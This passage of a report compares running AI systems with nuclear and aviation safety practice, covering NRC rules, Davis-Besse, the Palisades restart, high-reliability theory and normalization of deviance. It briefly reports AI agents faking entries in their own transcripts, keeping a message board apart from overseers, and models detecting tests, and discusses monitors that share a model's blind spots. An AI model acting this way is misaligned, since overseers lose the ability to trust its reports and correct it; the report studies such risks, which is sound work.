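When a plant makes a change without NRC approval, it must record why approval wasn't needed and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years. It must keep records of equipment changes until the licence ends, but records of procedure changes for only five years. After that, staff may have to rely on memory to know why a procedure includes a particular step.

The rule's main weakness is that the plant's operator answers the questions itself. Southern California Edison used the rule when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant, finishing in 2011. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspectors found wear in more than 3,000 others. The company closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a 2009 NRC inspection had missed weaknesses in the company's evaluation. A full NRC review might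 also have missed the fault, because the fault came from a computer model that underestimated how fast steam would flow past the tubes.

Under the IAEA's standards, plants should also sort modifications by their importance to safety. They must limit the number and duration of temporary modifications so that stopgaps do not accumulate and become the plant's normal state.

### Maintenance, event reports and small problems

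The maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, covers equipment that wears out even if nobody modifies it. A plant might set a target of no more than two failed starts per diesel generator in two years. If a generator misses the target, staff have to set a goal for improving it and track it until it improves. They also have to assess the risk before taking equipment out of service. If mechanics plan to overhaul diesel A on Tuesday, someone checks that nobody will be working on diesel B that day and that no storm is likely to bring down the power lines.

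Plants have to tell the NRC about certain events, with deadlines that depend on how urgent they are.

| Deadline | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency |
| 4 hours | Staff begin a shutdown that the technical specifications require |
| 8 hours | Staff find serious damage to a barrier that holds in radioactive material |
| 60 days | The plant sends a written report on the event and its cause |

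If the staff in the earlier example begin shutting down at 8:00 on Thursday, they must call the NRC by noon, even though nobody has been hurt and the cooling still works.

Most problems are too small to report to a regulator, and these go into the plant's corrective action programme. Large plants log several thousand a year. Suppose an operator sees oil under diesel B and writes a report before her shift ends. The shift manager decides at once whether the diesel can still do its job, because if it can't, the 72-hour deadline starts. The next morning, a group of managers ranks the report by severity and assigns it an owner and a due date. A loose fitting needs only a repair, but if this is the third leak in a year, the owner also has to find out why the earlier repairs failed. Staff close the report once they have done the work and checked it.

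Federal quality rules require plants to find the cause of a significant problem and prevent it from recurring. Minor problems only need to be corrected. This saves effort, but a serious fault can first appear as a series of minor ones, each assigned to a different person and quickly repaired.

### Davis-Besse, 2002 to 2004

On 6 March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole more than six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was left there to hold in the coolant, at a pressure of more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. Boric acid, which plants add to the coolant to help control the reaction, had been leaking through the nozzle for years.

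Staff had recorded several symptoms. From 1999, rust-coloured particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors so quickly that workers had to change them every few days. Acid deposits repeatedly coated the air coolers. During refuelling in 2000, workers saw reddish-brown deposits on the lid and did not remove them all. Engineers had proposed larger inspection openings in 1990, but managers kept postponing the work. Staff dealt with the filters, coolers and deposits through the corrective action programme, but nobody established that the problems had the same cause.

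The NRC also missed a chance to find the hole sooner. After other plants found cracked nozzles, it asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy, the operator, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency accepted a compromise shutdown date of 16 February. Its inspector general concluded that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

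The NRC then barred a restart without its approval and set up an oversight panel of its own managers and specialists. The panel held regular public meetings and kept a checklist of what FirstEnergy had to fix.

| Restart condition | What it involved |
|---|---|
| Explain the failure | Find the management causes as well as the technical ones |
| Repair the equipment | Fit a lid from an unfinished plant in Michigan and check other safety systems |
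| Repair the programmes | Overhaul the corrective action programme and the checks for acid leaks |
| Change the organisation | Replace senior managers and measure whether staff felt free to raise concerns |
| Show readiness | Test the reactor for leaks at full pressure and pass inspections of how the crews worked |

During the wider checks, engineers found that debris from a large pipe break could have blocked the emergency cooling water, a fault unrelated to the lid. When an inspection in December 2003 found weaknesses in the control room crews' work, FirstEnergy had to correct them and undergo another inspection. The head of the NRC's regional office approved the restart on 8 March 2004, two years after the discovery. As a condition, FirstEnergy had to pay for outside assessments of its operations, engineering, corrective actions and safety culture every year for five years.

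In 2010, inspectors found cracked nozzles in the replacement lid too. The cracks had come back sooner than expected, so the new lid had not solved the underlying materials problem, but the better inspections caught them before a comparable hole formed.

### Palisades, 2022 to 2026

Palisades, an 805-megawatt reactor in Michigan, started commercial operation in 1971 and closed on 20 May 2022. Staff removed the fuel within weeks, and the owner, Entergy, transferred the licence to Holtec, which was supposed to dismantle the plant. Holtec soon decided to restart the reactor instead, although no US plant had ever returned to operation from decommissioning.

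According to the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant*, to restart the plant Holtec had to get approval to restore the licence terms of an operating plant, return the equipment to a safe condition and make any repairs or upgrades those terms required. The NRC set up a restart panel on 27 November 2023 with members from several of its offices. Under the NRC's *Palisades Restart Panel Charter*, the panel stays in place until commercial operation resumes.

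| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | The NRC has approved all the licence amendments needed |
| 25 August 2025 | Holtec withdraws the plant's closure certificate |
| 30 August 2026 | Staff begin loading fuel |
| 21 September 2026 | Holtec announces a halt because a fuel assembly has tilted |
| 30 November 2026 | Holtec has loaded all 204 assemblies and closed the reactor |

On 25 August 2025 Palisades legally became an operating plant again and returned to the NRC's normal oversight, but its reactor had no fuel. Repairs took much longer than regulatory approval. An inspection in 2024 had found extensive damage to the steam generator tubes, which separate radioactive water from the steam that drives the turbine. Michigan Public (2025) reported in December that Holtec had moved the restart from the end of that year to early 2026. By July 2026 Holtec had finished the large projects but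 still gave no restart date, according to Nuclear News' *Palisades* (2026).

Some critics wanted the NRC to stop the Palisades restart before fuel loading. Alan Blind, a retired engineer who once worked at the plant, argued in petitions that Holtec had not met the requirements for reporting the condition of the tubes (Michigan Public, *Palisades nuclear power plant returns to operating status three years after shutdown*, 2025). Residents pointed to safety violations at the plant in the early 2000s.

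When a fuel assembly at Palisades unexpectedly leaned over after the loading machine had released it, Holtec stopped loading. Engineers designed and built a special machine in two weeks to retrieve it. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that the plant is in cold shutdown, with the coolant below 200°F and at atmospheric pressure. Staff still have to test the control and safety systems, heat and pressurise the coolant, start the nuclear reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise the power in steps. The technical specifications require more equipment to be working at each stage, so a broken pump can delay the next stage without affecting the current one.

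In a letter of 13 October, *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), the NRC also reported a "chilled work environment" in the supply chain and quality assurance departments, where some employees hesitated to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation. Most staff elsewhere felt free to raise concerns. Managers had chances to notice the problem through the corrective action programme and other sources, but their attempts to fix it had failed. The NRC asked Holtec to submit, within 30 days, a plan for an independent evaluation.

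The NRC remained confident that these problems would not affect the restart, because other people independently check the work. That is reasonable if the checks are independent, but quality assurance staff do some of the checking, and supply chain staff handle the parts that go into the plant. If a buyer is too frightened to report a doubtful valve, everyone who later handles or checks it has less information. It would therefore be prudent to see at least the early results of the evaluation before the reactor starts.

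### Licensed operators and shift crews

Only people with an NRC licence, and trainees under their supervision, may work a reactor's controls. Candidates usually train for 18 months to two years, then take a written exam and a practical test in a simulator and around the plant. A reactor operator may work the controls, and a senior operator may also direct others. The licence lasts six years and is for a named plant, so an experienced operator who moves to another plant has to qualify there.

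Requalification training continues throughout an operator's career. Operators take a practical test every year and a written exam at least every two years. To keep an active licence, they must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who has spent six months in the planning office, for example, must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal shifts.

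Every reactor's operating licence requires a minimum crew, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2016). A plant with one reactor needs two senior operators and two reactor operators on shift while it runs, and one of each while it is shut down. If someone falls ill, plants typically have two hours to bring in a replacement.

With five crews, such a plant needs at least 20 licensed people. Suppose it employs 30 and loses three a year. If three-quarters of trainees qualify and training takes two years, the plant must start training four people each year and will always have eight in training. A manager who cancels one class to save money may see no effect until two years later, when the plant has too few replacements.

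Work-hour rules limit how much overtime a plant can use to cover a staff shortage. In 2026 the NRC gave Palisades a one-time exemption from the rules on days off and average weekly hours, until nine days before fuel loading. With no fuel in the reactor, a tired worker could not immediately cause a reactor accident, but could still install a part badly and leave a fault that could cause problems later.

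### Keeping knowledge as staff retire

Licensing covers control room staff, but plants also depend on engineers and mechanics who know why a pump vibrates in winter or where a drawing is wrong. IAEA guidance from 2006 describes how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US utility, decided whose knowledge to save first. Managers gave each employee two scores from 1 to 5, one for how soon they were likely to retire and one for how hard their knowledge would be to replace, then multiplied the two.

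| Employee | Retirement | Knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel specialist, retires within a year, no deputy | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Clerk, retires within a year, documented work | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Reactor engineer, retires in ten years, no deputy | 1 | 5 | 5 |

A score of 20 or more requires immediate action, such as hiring the specialist's successor early so the two can work together, recording her as she inspects the diesel, or redesigning the job so that nobody needs her special knowledge. The method works better for retirements than for resignations. The reactor engineer, for example, scores only 5 but could take a job elsewhere next month.

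Around 2010, surveys by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, found that almost 40% of plant employees would be eligible to retire within about five years. US reactors still went on producing about 90% of their maximum possible output, but this is only weak evidence that knowledge programmes worked. Many people stay after they become eligible to retire, and the closure of 13 US reactors between 2013 and 2022 freed experienced staff for other plants. IAEA publications rely mostly on case studies, which describe how plants run these programmes but not how many mistakes the programmes prevent.

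### US rules under revision

Many of these rules may soon change. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directs the NRC to speed up licensing and modernise its regulations. The agency has since finished some revisions and proposed much larger ones.

| Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licensing hearings | More flexible rules in force since 15 May 2026 |
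| Use of test data from government demonstration reactors | Final rule announced in October 2026 |
| Security and fitness for duty | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Change screening under 50.59 | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Licensing of control room staff, and reports of non-emergency events | Proposed in September 2026 |

The hearing rule comes from the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026). *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes the October rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the September proposal would add flexibility in licensing control room staff and cut routine record-keeping. As of July, the NRC planned to publish the final change-screening rule on 29 December, according to a timeline from the Nuclear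 Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank.

Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes two changes to 50.59. Plants could use risk calculations to show that a modification causes no more than a minimal increase in risk. They could also change some methods of analysis without NRC review if they adopt an acceptable programme for checking those methods and their uncertainties. The NRC says the whole July package could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion.

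Calculating risk could make decisions more consistent, since two engineers may disagree about what "minimal" means. Plants have long records of how often diesels and pumps fail to base the calculations on. But a calculation covers only the failures that someone has put into the model. When the NRC let Davis-Besse run until February 2002, it relied partly on a risk estimate that included cracked nozzles but left out the acid corroding the reactor's lid.

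## How far does the comparison with aviation and nuclear power hold?

Researchers disagree about why some organisations run dangerous technology for decades with few serious accidents. Some credit how their staff work, which an AI company could copy. Others argue that certain technologies will eventually fail whatever their staff do. If AI is one of them, better drills and records would help an AI company but could not prevent every failure.

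### High-reliability organisations

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that could easily have had disasters but hadn't, starting with US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, soon joined them. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group relied on close observation because questionnaires are of little use to researchers who don't yet know what to ask. In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarised the findings as five habits.

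| Habit | What people do | At the furniture retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study near misses, and treat a quiet period as a reason to look harder | Staff investigate a leak that a tester found before any customer did |
| Reluctance to simplify | Look for several explanations of an odd event | Staff suspect the prompt edit but also check the order-lookup tool |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a few people who always know what the system is doing | Someone reads a sample of conversations every day |
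| Commitment to resilience | Practise handling surprises | Staff hold a drill in which the usual off switch fails |
| Deference to expertise | In a crisis, let whoever knows most decide, whatever their rank | The engineer on call removes the refund tool without asking a manager |

The researchers chose these organisations because they had excellent safety records. Suppose 90% of hazardous plants hold a daily safety meeting, and the share is the same among plants that have had accidents. A researcher who visits only plants with clean records will find that most hold the meeting and may credit it for their safety. Roberts concedes that most researchers in the field still choose cases this way, and that "HRO", short for high-reliability organisation, has become a marketing label.

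The organisations also had advantages that AI companies lack. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that by La Porte's own description, the people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing" and their technology rarely changes. The Berkeley group watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. An AI company that delays a release may lose customers to a competitor.

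Deference to expertise has limits too. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on a carrier may abort a landing, but this works because flying round again is almost always safe there. At a busy airport, pilots who aborted landings have come close to aircraft taking off on another runway. Pausing an internal AI test is usually safe in the same way, but withdrawing a model that ambulance dispatchers depend on can create a new danger, so the engineer on call needs a prepared fallback as well as permission to act.

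Leveson and colleagues also object that the theory treats reliability and safety as the same thing. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although its parts, including the software, worked as specified. Its legs produced a normal burst of noise as they unfolded, and the software registered the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The difference matters for AI metrics, because an agent that failed every run of a task by leaking an address would get a perfect 1 on the consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, since the result is the same each time.

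### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the opposing theory after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee (complexity) and where faults spread before anyone has time to understand them (tight coupling). At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave partly contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken idea of the reactor's condition. Adding backups may not help, because each one makes the system more complicated.

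Perrow's ranking of industries does not fit the accident record well. He placed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining ranks lower on his chart but has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly from how often they failed, which would make the argument circular.

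Leveson and colleagues add that engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system's parts. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. Engineers can also remove a hazard instead of adding a backup.

Neither theory is easy to disprove, because a crash seems to support Perrow and a long decline in crashes seems to support the Berkeley group. Perrow's two properties are still useful to designers. An agent that reads web pages, remembers what it read and makes payments is both complex and tightly coupled. The retailer's $200 limit loosens the coupling, because a person has to review larger refunds before they go out.

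### People and AI as one organisation

Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, applied this research to AI early on. Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, people and AI must work together as a high-reliability organisation, because powerful technology magnifies human mistakes. The AI should monitor its own behaviour for anomalies, combine different models so that one model's error doesn't decide the outcome, and pass each problem to the person best able to handle it.

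So organisations that can't reach high reliability shouldn't use AI for dangerous work. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events, where it found 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alerts were wrong. Officers at a desk could check these alerts one by one, since there were only about 179 per event. An officer facing someone who may be armed has no time to check an alert, and Dietterich doubts that any organisation could use the same tool safely in police body cameras. This is a strong argument for approving a system together with its users, as the US government did when it let selected organisations use Claude Mythos 5 again.

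Dietterich also wants the AI to watch the people it works with for overconfidence and complacency, and to have the power to halt operations. This is harder to defend, because a monitor that stops work without good reason causes incidents of its own, and complacent managers are the people most likely to switch it off.

Later writers have tried to apply the five habits to AI companies. A 2022 blog post, *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, describes the habits as sensible but unlikely to transfer easily, because reactor and hospital staff usually find out quickly when they have made a mistake and AI researchers often don't. It suggests that designing new aircraft might be a closer comparison than daily flying. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) likens its proposed rules for researchers, such as public audits, to the habits of high-reliability organisations.

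*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recommends many of the same practices but warns that managers can't simply install a safety culture. Letting people raise concerns achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand which concerns will stop the work. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) favours choosing tools from several industries according to the type of harm, rather than transferring one industry's whole system. That approach suits the four tasks of operating an AI system, because each industry helps much more with some of them than with others.

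### The four tasks compared

| Task | AI | Aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | The company restricts or rolls back the model and usually investigates itself | The regulator can ground a type of aircraft, and an independent board investigates | Fixed deadlines require staff to repair a backup or shut down |
| Rule changes | The company tests and approves its own changes | The regulator approves designs and can order corrections | Eight questions decide whether the regulator must approve a change |
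| Return to service | The company usually decides, often without published conditions | The regulator approves the repair, then mechanics sign for each aircraft | After a serious failure, the regulator may require a checklist before restart |
| Staff turnover | Companies set their own training and handovers | Pilots need a type rating, regular checks and recent flights | Operators need a licence for the plant, and each shift needs a minimum crew |

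For incident response, the nuclear industry's deadlines transfer best to AI. OpenAI already has a similar rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes. AI deadlines have to be far shorter than the three days a nuclear plant may get to repair a diesel generator, because agents act within seconds. Aviation's option of grounding a whole fleet has no equivalent for models whose weights people have downloaded.

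Screening questions can also be used for rule changes. The retailer could ask whether a change gives the assistant a new tool, loosens a limit or hides anything from its monitors, and require a second approver if any answer is yes. The answers need different evidence, however, because a nuclear engineer can calculate a diesel generator's spare capacity, while an AI system's operators can learn the effect of a new prompt line only by testing it. Waiting for a regulator's approval also doesn't suit an emergency filter against a jailbreak that attackers are already using.

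The 737 MAX review is a good template for returning an AI system to service, because the FAA published a list of problems, required a fix for each and had outside specialists check the result. An AI company can test a few copies of a model instead of inspecting every one, as long as they cover each kind of chip and server. But the review's pace doesn't suit AI, because it took 20 months and Microsoft normally offers a model for only 18.

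The rules on minimum crews and recent practice would help with staff turnover and carry over with little change. For example, an engineer who hasn't performed a rollback for 90 days could repeat the drill before going on call. The reactor operator's licence for one plant would have to become a short qualification for one AI system, renewed after major changes. Reactor operators train for 18 months to two years, which is too long here because the supplier might retire the model before the trainee qualified.

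Some of the differences are political rather than technical. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. In those industries, governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, companies have to show that their products meet the standard, and inspectors check. AI companies mostly set their own limits. Governments could set limits for AI too, but they would first need a way to measure whether a model met them.

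### Where the technologies differ

The FAA's target for catastrophic failures, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is one per billion flight hours. Nobody could prove such a low rate by flying. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead calculate the rate from how the parts work, how often each one fails and what each failure leads to. AI developers can't make that calculation, because they don't understand the inner workings of their models well enough to list the ways the models can fail.

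AI developers can partly make up for this with volume. A chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day reaches three billion in a month. But volume helps only if someone notices each failure, and many harms from AI are hard to see. Kroll and colleagues describe software that US health care providers used to choose patients for extra care. The software used past spending as a measure of illness. Less is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the software underestimated their needs while working as designed, and no single decision looked like an accident.

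Experience with AI models also goes out of date quickly, because companies replace them within months and a record built up on one model is weak evidence about its successor. Aircraft carriers have had only a few major changes in about 75 years, so lessons from one deployment help on the next. Test cases, drills and the reasons for old rules stay useful for longer than a model's record, so operators should put most of their effort into keeping those.

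One fault can affect every copy of a model at once. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a faulty update to security software that stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Shared faults also weaken backups, as they can with a nuclear plant's two diesel generators. If a model and a second one that checks its work each miss one dangerous request in 40, and their errors are independent, both miss one in 1,600. If half of each model's misses come from a weakness they share, both miss about one in 80, 20 times as many. Two copies of the same model probably share most of their weaknesses, so a check written in ordinary code or done by a person adds more protection than a second copy.

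Attackers learn from failed attempts, so a jailbreak test from March may prove little in June, even if the model hasn't changed. Aviation and nuclear plants guard against sabotage too, but most of their failure rates describe parts that nobody is trying to break. Cybersecurity is a better guide here. Kierans and colleagues take from it continuous monitoring, coordinated reporting of flaws and a duty on developers to fix them.

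AI operators also have some advantages over airlines. After the Airbus A320 fault in 2025, airlines had to change a computer on each affected aircraft, whereas an AI company can restore an earlier version for all its users from one place. Investigators can read what an agent wrote before it acted, while air accident investigators often have to infer what a pilot was thinking. FAA staff spent about 50 hours testing the MAX in flight and in simulators, while the retailer can run each of its 300 refund cases five times overnight at little cost.

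These advantages have limits. Rollback doesn't recover money or unsend a message. Some of OpenAI's agents faked entries in their own transcripts. Unlike aircraft parts, models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

### What happened when hospitals borrowed the practices

Hospitals have probably tried hardest to copy high-reliability organisations. They have good reason to, because errors injure many patients, and Chassin and Loeb (2013) reported in *High-Reliability Health Care* that no hospital had achieved consistent excellence throughout. In *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026) found 11 studies from 2016 to 2025, none of them a randomised trial. Five compared harm to patients with some measure of high-reliability practice.

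| Setting | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,685 nurses | Survey at one time | Fewer medication errors and falls where nurses reported more high-reliability practices |
| 32 US children's hospitals | Followed for three years, no comparison group | Serious safety events fell by 32%, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days |
| 25 US children's hospitals | Survey at one time | No clear link between overall high-reliability score and harm |
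| One US veterans' hospital | Followed for three years | Potentially serious events fell from 103.9 to 41.9 per 10,000 patients, with no significant change in serious ones |
| 18 US veterans' facilities and 121 others | Before and after, with a comparison group | More reports, but no significant difference in serious events |

The 32% fall is large, but other changes may explain some of it. The hospitals' network also required care bundles, which are short sets of proven steps for preventing a particular harm, such as infection from a tube in a vein. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the effect of the bundles from that of the wider programme. The study of 18 veterans' facilities had the strongest design and found no clear reduction in serious harm, though serious harm is rare enough that the study could have missed a modest reduction.

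In *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021) sorted 25 children's hospitals into four groups by amount of harm. Each extra point on the overall high-reliability score went with 9% lower odds of being in a worse group (odds ratio 0.91), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 1.05, so the result is also consistent with no effect. The association was stronger for the safety culture score alone, with 37% lower odds per point (odds ratio 0.63, interval 0.42 to 0.95).

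The safety culture result is encouraging but weak. The researchers tested four scores, and if the scores were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). The hospitals also rated themselves. Randall and colleagues suggest that major changes, such as mergers or new leaders, may have hidden some benefits, since only five of the 33 hospitals had gone two years without one. AI companies that double in size every year are likely to have the same problem.

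Counting reports can make a good programme look bad. The 18 veterans' facilities reported more events after adopting the practices, and their recorded adverse events rose slightly while those at other facilities fell. Staff may have become more willing to report, and an AI company that encourages reporting should expect a similar rise.

*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* mentions a hospital group that reported no serious safety events after nine years of effort. The author doubted the figure, and the group's own staff had decided which events to count.

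In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) attributes hospitals' limited progress on safety to their focus on doctors and nurses, who control little of the system around them. Aviation redesigned the whole system, both its organisations and its aircraft. Anaesthetists did better than most of medicine because they used safety engineering to reduce specific hazards. For AI operators, this is a reason to prefer software limits and off switches that have been tested to posters and training days.

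### How warning signs become normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape. Engineers had found eroded rings after earlier flights. The design did not allow for any erosion, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and managers came to accept the damage. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA objected, and Thiokol's managers approved the launch.

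The sociologist Diane Vaughan later named this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance. It can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly taking reckless risks with lives. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, wrote of the damaged rings: "They are warnings that something is wrong." *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer, recalls Feynman's finding that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight at one in 100,000, while engineers put it at one in 100.

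The shuttle's first 24 flights, all without a loss, could hardly show whether the engineers or the managers were right. The chance of such a run was 79% (0.99²⁴) if the engineers' figure was correct, and almost 100% if the managers' was. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or one in 67.5.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies face the same conditions. Competition discourages delay, and each release without a disaster makes the next one easier to approve. Warnings don't get passed between teams, and companies test their own products. Two events at OpenAI fit this pattern. In May, OpenAI noticed its agents' message board but the matter went no further, and on 27 June it decided to let the hacking test continue. OpenAI's new pause rule reverses the burden of proof, and the retailer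 should do the same in week 30. Three quiet weeks are a reason to check how many risky requests the assistant has handled, but they are not enough on their own to justify restoring the refund tool.

Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters to study, so they have the reverse of the Berkeley group's problem. Their sample leaves out organisations that tolerated odd signs for years and never had an accident. They accept that their cases show how the process works but not how often it ends badly. They also accept that AI companies are more aware of such risks than NASA was, and that a company may loosen a safety policy because it has learned something. One possible test is to check whether changes to a policy follow new safety evidence or competitors' moves. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause training would be one change to check, but a single change can't settle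 the question.

### Procedures that become ritual

People can keep following a procedure after the reason for it has gone. Roberts retells a story, probably invented, about a US Army gun crew on the eve of the Second World War. Each time the gun fired, one soldier stood aside with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody knew why. A veteran of the previous war explained that the stance dated from when a soldier had to hold the horses while the gun fired.

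The arm drill was harmless, but an empty safety check can give people false confidence. Some organisations appoint an official critic, but Kroll and colleagues report that experiments found little benefit when others knew the critic was only playing a role. Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test and found that it was vulnerable to rising interest rates. Staff then changed the assumptions in its risk model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that formal compliance allowed people in Japan's nuclear industry to overlook known dangers before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

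Rituals also take time. If three people each spend 20 minutes signing off every prompt edit, and the retailer makes 50 edits a month, sign-off takes 50 hours a month. To test whether this is worthwhile, a manager could slip ten edits with known faults into the queue, blocked from going live. If the reviewers catch eight, the check is useful. If they catch only one, the retailer should replace the signatures with an automatic run of the refund cases and save human review for edits that loosen a limit.
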